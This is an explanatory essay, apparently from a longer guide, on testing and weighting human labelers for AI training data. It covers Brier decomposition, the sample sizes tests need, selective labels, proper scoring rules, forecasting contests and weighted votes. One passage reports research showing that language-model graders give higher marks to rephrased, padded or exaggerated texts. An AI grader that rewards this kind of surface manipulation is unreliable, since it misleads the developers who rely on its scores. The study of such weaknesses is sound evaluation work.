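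*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the rule that a forecast is useful only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration. If miscalibration is larger, the labeler's forecasts are worse than always predicting the base rate. Ben's miscalibration is nine times his discrimination, but a developer can correct miscalibration with arithmetic. The same correction can't add discrimination that a labeler lacks.

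The same arithmetic makes the analysts' revisions useful. If a developer read an upward revision as an 82% chance of a beat and a downward one as 64%, the Brier score would be about 0.184, against 0.192 for always stating the base rate of 74%. That gain is small, and it would probably shrink on new companies, because the 82% and 64% come from the same 171 companies as the score.

Murphy's formula can't identify the fault by itself. Carla, who leans the wrong way, also has a discrimination of 0.01 and a miscalibration of 0.09, and so does Ana, who is noisy. The terms are squares, so they ignore direction. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, and who gets the highest possible discrimination. The developer has to look at the groups themselves:

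| Labeler | Stated probability | Share of events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10% | 40% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |
| Carla | 30% | 60% |
| Carla | 70% | 40% |
| Ana | 10% | 40% |
| Ana | 30% | 60% |
| Ana | 70% | 40% |
| Ana | 90% | 60% |

Events happen more often when Ben's forecasts are higher and less often when Carla's are higher. Ana's pattern jumps up and down, but real noise is rarely this tidy, and with more varied forecasts her results could look much like Ben's. Repeating some questions a few weeks later is a good way to tell Ana and Ben apart, because Ben will say 90% again, while Ana may well say 30%.

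Real labelers also use many different numbers. If no two forecasts are the same, each group contains one event, and every labeler seems to discriminate perfectly. The usual solution is to group forecasts into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but small groups still make labelers seem to discriminate better than they do. On 100 questions sorted into ten ranges, someone guessing at random would score about 0.02 for discrimination, twice Ben's real figure. A developer should therefore work out corrections like "read 90% as 60%" on half of the questions and test them on the other half.

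Prati and Johari describe an alternative, isotonic regression, that needs no ranges. It fits the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. That constraint is harmless for Ben, but for Carla the best such curve is a flat line at 50%, so her forecasts would appear useless. The method is therefore unsuitable when a developer suspects that some labelers give higher probabilities to less likely events.

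### How many questions a test needs

A labeler who is right 45% of the time does worse than a coin toss, but showing this takes about 780 independent questions. That assumes the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm about someone who is really at 50%, and an 80% chance of detecting someone who is really at 45%. For a true accuracy of p, the number needed is approximately:

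n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (0.5 − p)²

| True accuracy | Questions needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | 783 |
| 48% | 4,903 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. At ten minutes each, 780 questions take 130 hours, which would cost $5,850 to $13,000 at the rates xAI offered its finance experts. A shorter test is cheaper but lets more bad labelers through. On 100 questions, a labeler whose true accuracy is 45% has about an 18% chance of getting at least half right.

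Scoring a labeler's probabilities can reveal some faults sooner than counting right answers. Ben is right 60% of the time, so counting would never reveal his fault, but about 190 questions are enough to show that his Brier score is worse than 0.25.

The figure of 780 applies when the baseline's accuracy is known exactly, as a coin's is. Comparing a labeler with another person takes about 1,560 questions each, because the developer has to estimate both accuracies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. If their scores correlate at 0.5 because they find the same questions hard, this halves the number needed. The paper is about testing language models, but the same statistics apply to people.

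All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of questions about markets. If the whole market falls in March, most "buy" calls made in February fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, cites the survey statistician Leslie Kish's correction for this. When questions come in groups of n and results within a group have correlation ρ, the developer should divide the total number of questions by 1 + ρ(n − 1). If 780 stock questions are spread evenly over eight quarters, even a correlation of 0.05 within each quarter makes them worth only about 134 independent questions.

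Adding labelers doesn't solve the problem. If 39 people answer the same 20 questions, the developer has 780 answers, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth only about 91 independent answers. Giving each person a different set of 20 questions would test the group much better, though it would still reveal little about any one member.

When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error. The result was only as precise as one from about a ninth as many independent questions. Statistical corrections for grouping also need enough groups to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Eight quarters of stock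 picks provide only eight groups, however many stocks they cover.

### When only some outcomes are visible

Past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone gets to see. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a lender, who must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it, and an employer, who sees the job performance only of people it hires. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

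Suppose a loan officer approved 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of those 60 repaid. Her approvals were right 90% of the time, but nobody knows whether the 40 people she rejected would have repaid. She was right about 94 of the 100 applicants if all 40 would have defaulted, but only 54 if all 40 would have repaid.

Another problem with testing other people on her files is that the files show outcomes only for applicants she liked, so the developer can't tell whether a new labeler would have spotted good applicants among those she turned away. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the developer wants to improve.

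Researchers can sometimes get around this by comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained before trial, so researchers can see how such people behave when released. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, the lenient judge's cases help fill in the outcomes missing from the strict judge's record.

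Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for testing bail judges despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment prevented doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. This may be the best option available in medicine, but it's circular as a test of experts because it compares their judgment only with expert judgment.

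Public markets largely avoid the problem because anyone can look up what happened to a stock that a manager didn't buy, so Akepanidtaworn and colleagues could compare real sales with random ones. Records of completed trades are still selective because counterparties choose which offers to accept, so a test of someone's judgment should include the offers that nobody took. Loans, private companies and job applicants have no public price. For these, the cleanest solution, if the developer can afford the losses, is to approve a small random share of the cases that would otherwise be rejected and see what happens.

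### Why agreement is not a test

Checking whether experts agree can't show whether they are right, though it is quicker than waiting for outcomes. Two independent labelers who are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two who are each right 40% of the time. Labelers who have all learned the same mistake can agree every time.

Low agreement limits how accurate a group of labelers can be on average. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree on 48% of questions can't average more than 76% accuracy. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both people can give the same wrong answer.

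In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three psychiatrists who each rated 360 AI responses to mental-health messages. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and correctness. The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Agreement was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest for how well the response set boundaries and explained the AI's limits, at 0.087.

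Much of the disagreement behind the 0.087 came from consistent differences between raters, not carelessness, so adding more raters wouldn't average it out. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on boundaries. Of the 170 responses that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a response earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one accepted a response that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds.

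Some of this disagreement might disappear if the psychiatrists compared pairs of responses, as labelers usually do in RLHF, because a rater who marks everything two points lower than another rater would still prefer the same response. It wouldn't all disappear, since a rater who gives nearly every response a 2 has expressed no preference within most pairs.

The study didn't measure patient outcomes, so it can't show which psychiatrist's standard was better for users. If all three had shared the strictest one's standard, they would have given the same mark to most responses, but a developer still wouldn't know whether it helps people to be reminded that they are talking to an AI.

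## Eliciting probabilities and paying for accuracy

Nobody could check the psychiatrists' marks against the facts, because a 2 for boundaries isn't a prediction. A developer can avoid this problem by asking labelers for the probability of an event whose outcome will later be known. For example, "Which of these two trades is better?" can be replaced with "What is the probability that trade A returns more than trade B over the next four weeks?" The question needs a deadline and an agreed source for the answer, such as closing prices.

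A verdict also doesn't show how sure the labeler was. One labeler says "buy" whenever she thinks a trade is more likely than not to make money, another only when he is 80% sure, and the developer sees the same word from both. How sure a buyer should be depends on how much the trade could make or lose. A trade that makes $1 when it works and loses $2 when it fails is worth making only if its chance of working is above two in three. A developer who has the labeler's probability can compare it with that threshold, but can't tell from "buy" whether the labeler thought the trade met it. Asking only for the probability also keeps the labeler's risk tolerance out of the label.

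### Why honesty gets the best expected score

People adapt their answers to the developer's scoring rule. Suppose a developer deducts the gap between the stated probability and the outcome from a $1 payment. Someone who says 70% loses 30 cents if the event happens and 70 cents if it doesn't. This rule rewards exaggeration, because a labeler who believes the probability is 70% expects to lose 42 cents by saying so and only 30 cents by saying 100%.

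Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. The algebra is the same as in Murphy's formula. If a labeler believes the probability is p and states q, the score she expects is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the same derivation for 1 minus the Brier score, which is more convenient for payments because higher is better.

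The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the labeler gave to whatever happened. She expects p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero. That again happens only at q = p. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated probability of an event that doesn't happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
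|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

The logarithmic score suits a developer who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk. But a labeler who is certain and wrong even once can never repair their average. The developer also can't turn the score into a payment that never falls below zero, because that requires a rule with a worst possible score, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out.

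Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but different proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance, one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The second forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score, while the first does better under the spherical score, another proper rule.

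### Honest answers from people who are wrong

Reporting a belief honestly doesn't make it correct. Carla, the forecaster who leans the wrong way, says 70% about events that happen 40% of the time. Because she believes the 70%, she expects a Brier score of 0.21. She would refuse advice to say 40%, because she would expect it to worsen her score to 0.30. Her actual average is 0.33, so even though she follows her incentives perfectly, she does worse than if she always said 50%, which would score 0.25.

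Scores can improve beliefs indirectly, by giving people a reason to do research. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, counts this among the advantages of scoring rules. But the incentive is weak in fields where the baseline is hard to beat. Suppose half of all events happen, and ten minutes of research on an event would tell a labeler whether its chance is 60% or 40%. Her expected Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.24. Ten minutes cost $7.50 at the lowest rate xAI offered its finance experts, so the research pays for itself only if a difference of 1 in the Brier score is worth at least $750. A labeler already paid by the hour may need less incentive, but a bonus of a dollar or two per question would hardly matter.

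Other motives can distort reports. A cautious person may shade her answers towards 50% to avoid a bad result. A trader who owns a share may overstate the chance that it will fall, because a payment when it falls works like insurance. Hanson writes that people in the field don't usually consider such problems serious in practice, and that paying in lottery tickets deals with caution. A labeler with a Brier score of 0.16 could get an 84% chance of a fixed prize. Even a very cautious labeler prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Some people are reluctant to state numbers, so researchers often give them a standard menu of words or a wheel with an adjustable coloured slice.

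Even when the payments are too small to motivate research, proper scores help a developer build track records by discouraging exaggeration. A record of exaggerated forecasts would partly measure how much each person exaggerates. Scoring can also lead people who know little to skip questions. Suppose a developer pays 0.25 minus the Brier score, in dollars, and nothing for a skipped question. Someone with no information about an event would receive zero for answering 50% and expect to lose money with any other answer, so she may as well skip the question.

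This works only on people who know that they know little. Ben, who says 90% when he should say 60%, expects to earn 16 cents per question but loses 8. He will keep answering until his losses change his mind or the developer stops asking him.

### Paying for improvements to the current estimate

A developer who pays each of several labelers for a good score on the same question may buy the same information several times. Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule. The developer publishes a current probability, and anyone may replace it with a new one. Each person who does so receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced.

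Under the logarithmic rule, a labeler who moves the estimate from 60% to 80% earns ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, if the event happens. If it doesn't, she loses ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. She breaks even on average if the true chance is about 71%. If it is 80%, she gains 0.09 on average, and if it is 60%, she loses 0.10. Anyone whose changes tend to make the estimate worse, as measured by the logarithmic score, loses money on average. A labeler who only repeats what everyone already knows leaves the estimate unchanged and earns nothing.

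Here three labelers change an estimate that starts at 50%:

| Change | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, 50% to 60% | +0.18 | −0.22 |
| Second labeler, 60% to 80% | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Third labeler, 80% to 60% | −0.29 | +0.69 |
| Total | +0.18 | −0.22 |

The developer pays only for the overall movement from 50% to 60%. The second and third labelers have in effect bet against each other, and if the true chance is 60%, the third wins 0.10 on average for correcting the mistake. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the total payment depends on only the first and last estimates. Starting from 50%, the total can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. If each unit is worth $100, the developer risks at most $69 per question, however many people take part.

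The rule also avoids the adverse selection that distorts trading records. It accepts every change at a known price, so nobody selects which of a labeler's judgments count. It works even if she is the only participant, whereas an ordinary market needs someone willing to take the other side of her trade.

A labeler who can report twice might move the estimate the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it, so it is safer to allow only one report per person on each question. If most labelers share a mistake, the estimate stays wrong unless a dissenter has enough money to keep moving it back.

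### When labelers can't be charged

Hanson's rule requires participants to deposit enough to cover their worst possible loss, which is 0.69 units for the second labeler above. Few people would accept a labeling job on those terms. Hanson also wrote in 2003 that gambling laws were probably the main barrier to wider use of real-money markets for collecting information. Research projects have often avoided the issue. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes two forecasting markets funded by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. DAGGRE paid its roughly 300 monthly users a total of $3,000 a month, none of it for performance. SciCast planned to pay users nothing.

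Paying for good forecasts without penalizing bad ones removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose a labeler's payment in dollars is 0.25 minus her Brier score, with negative amounts replaced by zero. If she believes an outcome is 60% likely, she expects to earn 5.4 cents by reporting 60% and 15 cents by reporting 100%, because exaggerating raises her payment when she is right and loses her nothing when she is wrong.

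A developer can instead pay 1 minus the Brier score, in dollars, for each question. This payment is never negative, and honest answers still earn the most on average, but someone who says 50% every time collects 75 cents per question. Another option is to give every labeler a stake at the start, deduct losses from it, and let those who skip every question keep it all. This preserves the reason to abstain, but the developer pays some people who answer nothing. The stake must also cover the largest possible loss, because a labeler who has run out of money has nothing more to lose, as in the forgiving scheme. Testing candidates first reduces the number of stakes a developer wastes.

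Play money is cheaper still. Labelers start with a balance of points, and the developer holds a draw for one real prize. Witkowski and colleagues note that if each labeler's chance of winning is proportional to their balance, each does best by maximising their expected balance. Giving the prize to whoever has the most points would not create this incentive.

Wagering mechanisms let the labelers fund one another's rewards. In a simple version, which Witkowski and colleagues credit to Kilgour and Gerchak, each person receives their own score minus the average score of everyone else. Say four people each put $1 into a pool and forecast an event that then happens:

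| Stated probability | Score (1 minus Brier) | Average of the other three | Returned from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.70 | $1.26 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.74 | $1.10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.77 | $0.98 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.85 | $0.66 |

The payouts always add up to the $4 collected, and nobody can lose more than their dollar. A labeler still does best by reporting honestly, because her own report doesn't affect the average she is compared with. But Witkowski and colleagues describe schemes that multiply one person's score by a number based on other people's reports. If those people are well informed, they tend to give high probabilities to events that happen, so the multiplier is larger when an event happens, and a labeler can gain by overstating its probability.

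A more basic drawback for a developer who doubts the whole group is that pools reward people for beating their colleagues rather than a baseline. If all four labelers are worse than a coin toss, the least bad one still makes money. The average participant also earns nothing, so people who realise they are below average have no reason to join unless someone else provides the stake.

### How a prize for first place distorts forecasts

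Many organisers reward only the top-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone by score. This can badly distort the forecasts. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a 50% chance. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, even though she is the only one who is right about the probability. She could raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by saying 0% or 100%.

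An extreme forecast lowers a forecaster's average score but makes the score more variable, which helps when only first place wins a prize. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle, told its staff that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. Witkowski and colleagues cite this as rational behaviour that gives the organiser worse forecasts and diverts effort from improving them.

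Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve her chance of winning by giving probabilities that are too moderate. So it isn't always true, as people commonly reply, that luck evens out over many questions and honesty wins in the end. Suppose her rivals say 50% about every event, while she knows which outcome has a 90% chance each time. With nine events, if she says 90%, she wins when at least seven go her way, which happens 94.7% of the time. If she says 70% instead, her expected lead is smaller, but she needs only six and wins 99.2% of the time.

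Monroe and colleagues showed that the incentive to hedge persists however many events there are, but weakens as their number grows. With 32 events, the contestant in this example would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest, so hedging could gain her less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts. The danger of hedging is therefore greatest in short contests and among people who are behind.

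If a developer pays every labeler by a proper score but renews contracts only for the top tenth, labelers are still competing for renewal, and those in the middle of the ranking have good reason to gamble. Keeping everyone who beats a fixed standard removes the competition, though labelers just below the standard may still take risks to reach it.

### Fairer contests and what they cost

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy only if it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a contest has only as many possible results as entrants, while a labeler can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to her report won't affect whether she wins.

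Their solution, called ELF, turns a wagering pool into a lottery. Each entrant's share of the pool becomes their chance of winning the whole prize, so the four labelers in the earlier table would have chances of 31.5%, 27.5%, 24.5% and 16.5%. A better score always means a better chance, so honesty is optimal. But skill has little effect on who wins, because no entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

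A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty is optimal only if the labelers treat the events as unrelated, which would be a poor assumption for shares that rise and fall together. I-ELF may also need a very large number of events. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the winner of a 100-person contest is within 0.1 of the best entrant in average squared error, a loose standard given that only 0.08 separates Ben from a coin toss. According to formulas from Frongillo and colleagues, about 1,500 independent events are enough if everyone is honest and the highest score wins. For I-ELF, the formulas guarantee this result only with about 440,000. Both figures allow for the worst case, so a real contest might need far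 fewer.

Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that needs about as few events as the ordinary contest. It also picks the winner at random, but the odds depend more strongly on total scores while still changing smoothly with each report. Contestants may misreport their beliefs slightly, but they have no reason to stray far from them. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to labelers who forecast over repeated rounds, so that honesty remains strictly optimal even if they plan ahead.

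Organisers dislike choosing winners by lottery. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no significant competition that had used either kind of lottery, and designed a contest without one. They note that outcomes are noisy. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible score. WOMAC instead compares each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants. It picks those contestants by their results on the other questions, so real outcomes still matter.

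Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and one with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored people on between 5 and 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary scores did. Averaging roughly the best 5% of contestants gave the most accurate comparison forecast, though the exact share made little difference.

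The argument that contestants will report honestly is weaker for WOMAC. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty can be a stable strategy if organisers score forecasts against the true probabilities, but nobody knows those, and the proof doesn't cover the estimates WOMAC uses instead. It also assumes that contestants' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. In a field where even the best experts tend to expect recent trends to continue, WOMAC would penalise a contestant who correctly disagreed with them. A developer in such a field should also keep scoring people against outcomes. It can avoid most of these problems by paying each person for their own score. Witkowski and colleagues say that organisers prefer a single prize because it attracts publicity and avoids many small payments, but neither reason matters much to a company that already pays its labelers.

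### Scoring written feedback

Labelers also write critiques, which the Brier formula can't score directly. Recent methods use a language model to convert the text into a form that a proper scoring rule can score. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, tried this on students' reviews of each other's homework in two university algorithms classes. A language model read the instructors' reviews and listed the points they made, such as whether a proof was correct. For each point, it judged from the student's review whether the student agreed, disagreed or didn't mention it. The scoring rule compared those answers with the instructor's and treated an unmentioned point as a forecast equal to the base rate.

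Lu and colleagues build on an earlier rule that discourages bluffing in this way. Suppose 40% of proofs are correct. A student who calls a proof correct scores 1 if it is and 0.17 if it isn't. A student who calls it wrong scores 0.83 if it is wrong and 0 if it isn't. A student who says nothing scores 0.5. Someone who hasn't read the proof has an expected score of 0.5 with any of these choices, so they gain nothing by inventing an opinion.

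Lu and colleagues kept the rule proper while adjusting the weight of each point so that scores would match the marks instructors had given the reviews. The scores' correlation with those marks was 0.72, against 0.29 for the best earlier version. Honesty is guaranteed only if the language model reverses the meaning of a student's comment less than half the time and reads the instructor's review perfectly. Even if the model misreads students more often than that, a student who knows nothing can't expect to score higher than they would by saying "I don't know".

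For a developer whose experts are unreliable, the more serious assumption is that the instructor's review is reliable. An algorithms instructor knows whether a proof works, but if a fund manager with a poor record writes the reference review, the scoring rule will reward labelers for predicting the manager's opinions. For market commentary, a developer would do better to extract the checkable claims and score them against later events.

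Asking a language model to grade a critique against a reference is easier, but invites manipulation. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Grades from language models matched human ratings best. But when the researchers rephrased texts, added empty sentences or made claims more extreme, these grades rose significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on which of four models did the grading. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave much higher marks to medical answers after another model had rewritten them from little more than the question. So a labeler could expect to do well by sounding authoritative without doing the work.

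The most robust method in the study splits the reference into separate statements and asks a language model whether the labeler's text supports each one. It then subtracts the support the same text gives to statements from an unrelated reference. Generic praise tends to support both, so it scores low. None of the 30 manipulations raised the method's scores significantly, even though the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was easy to fool when it graded texts directly. The method also detected when the researchers removed or damaged information in 34 of 37 tests.

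This robustness comes with lower agreement with human ratings. On one set of homework reviews, the method's correlation with those ratings was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the best direct grader, although the gap was smaller on the other three datasets with ratings. In theory, rewriting a text without adding information can't increase how much it reveals about the reference. That protects the actual scores only if the language model's estimates stay accurate for every manipulation a labeler might try, which Xu and colleagues call a strong condition. They tested a fixed list of tricks, whereas labelers paid by the score would keep looking for new ones.

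## Weighting labelers by their track records

A developer who has scored a group of labelers on past questions can use the scores to decide whom to keep and how much weight to give each answer when the labelers disagree about a new question.

### The best weights for independent labelers

Suppose a share is equally likely to go up or down, and a labeler is right with probability p in either case. If the share is about to rise, she says "up" with probability p. If it is about to fall, she says "up" with probability 1 − p. Hearing "up" from her therefore multiplies the odds of a rise by p/(1 − p), and hearing "down" divides them by the same number. If the labelers' errors are independent, the developer can multiply everyone's factors together. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which each labeler's weight is:

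w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds the weights of everyone who said "up", subtracts the weights of everyone who said "down", and chooses "up" if the total is positive. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule is right more often when the labelers are independent and the developer knows their accuracies. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof.

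| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

One labeler at 90% outweighs five at 60% who all disagree with her, because five weights of 0.41 add up to only about 2.03.

If three labelers who are right 40% of the time say "up" and one who is right 70% of the time says "down", a simple vote favours "up" by three to one. The weighted total is 3 × (−0.41) − 0.85, or about −2.06, which puts the probability of a rise at about 11%. The three "up" answers count as evidence for "down" because these labelers are usually wrong. Giving those answers zero weight would leave the probability at 30%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight amounts to reversing someone's vote, and warns that this can cause problems in real life even though it is mathematically optimal.

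When the two answers aren't equally likely to begin with, the developer adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total. About 74% of the companies in Polymarket's earnings contracts beat their forecasts, which gives a starting total of 1.05. If a labeler with 70% accuracy predicts a miss, the total falls to 0.20, so a beat is still 55% likely.

The formula can also overrate labelers when one answer is correct much more often than the other. Someone who says "beat" every time is right 74% of the time, and the formula would give them a weight of 1.05, although their answers contain no information. The formula assumes that a labeler is equally accurate whichever answer is true. To drop that assumption, the developer can work out how often the labeler says "beat" before beats and how often before misses, and multiply the odds by the ratio of the two. For the person who always says "beat",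 both figures are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### Why short records need shrinkage

The developer never knows a labeler's true accuracy, only how she did on some questions. A labeler who gets 8 of 20 right has a raw weight of −0.41, but a quarter of people who guess at random would do as badly or worse. Someone who gets 5 out of 5 right has an infinite raw weight and would outvote everybody else.

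Berend and Kontorovich's solution is to start each labeler with an imaginary record of α right answers and β wrong ones. If she then gets k out of m real questions right, her weight is:

w = ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

Berend and Kontorovich proved that these weights give the best chance of a correct decision if the imaginary record matches how accuracy varies among labelers. The last column below uses an imaginary record of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a prior centred on 50%.

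| Record | Raw weight | Weight with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 80 of 200 | −0.41 | −0.27 |
| 400 of 1,000 | −0.41 | −0.37 |

If the four labelers in the earlier example had each answered only 20 test questions, and the first three had gotten 8 right each and the fourth 14, the probability of a rise would be 42% instead of 11%.

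This prior implies that about two-thirds of labelers have true accuracies between 45% and 55%. That seems reasonable for picking stocks, but too pessimistic for checking arithmetic. A developer who has tested many people can estimate the spread of true accuracies from their scores. On a 100-question test, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 7, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5 (√(7² − 5²) ≈ 5), which is what a prior worth 100 answers implies.

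Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts with accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. The shrunken weights did best at every record length. Raw log-odds weights needed records of about 60 questions to beat a cruder rule that weighted each expert by their measured accuracy minus one half. Real labelers in a competitive field differ much less in accuracy than these simulated experts, so raw weights would need even longer records.

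### Labelers who share a source of error

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the weights. If the three labelers who said "up" all got their answer from the same newsletter, they should count as one labeler. The total is then −0.41 − 0.85 = −1.26, and the probability of a rise is about 22% instead of 11%.

The damage grows with the size of the group. If 25 labelers who are each right 60% of the time all say "up", the formula gives a 99.996% probability of a rise. If they are all repeating one source, the probability should be only 60%, and a model trained on the formula's output will be far too confident.

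A rough correction is to divide each weight by Kish's factor, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is now the number of labelers in the group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the three labelers count as one and a half, and the probability of a rise is about 19%. To estimate the correlation, the developer can check how often two labelers are wrong on the same test question. Two independent labelers with 60% accuracy should both be wrong 16% of the time, so if they are both wrong 30% of the time, their errors are substantially correlated. But 20 labelers form 190 pairs, and short records are too little data to estimate 190 correlations well. Grouping people by something the developer can observe, such as their employer or the research they read, is usually safer. Another option is the contribution-weighted model, which weights people by how much they improve the group's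 forecast.

McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review of the field, list correlated experts among its main unsolved problems.

### Cooke's classical model

The most widely used method of weighting experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear accidents, food-borne diseases and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat. It applies to numerical quantities, such as next year's oil price, and not to yes-or-no questions. It works as follows:

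1. The analyst asks each expert about ten seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, such that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals that these values create. An accurate expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them there. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would miss those percentages by at least as much as this one did, so higher is better.
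3. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over all plausible values. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
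5. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions, with their misses split evenly between the two ends:

| Expert | True answers outside the 5%–95% range | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Second | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 |

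With a cut-off of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight, and the other two get about 85% and 15%. The third expert's ranges are the narrowest, but calibration varies much more than information, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the cut-off also helps make the weights a proper scoring rule in the long run, so experts gain nothing by misstating their ranges.

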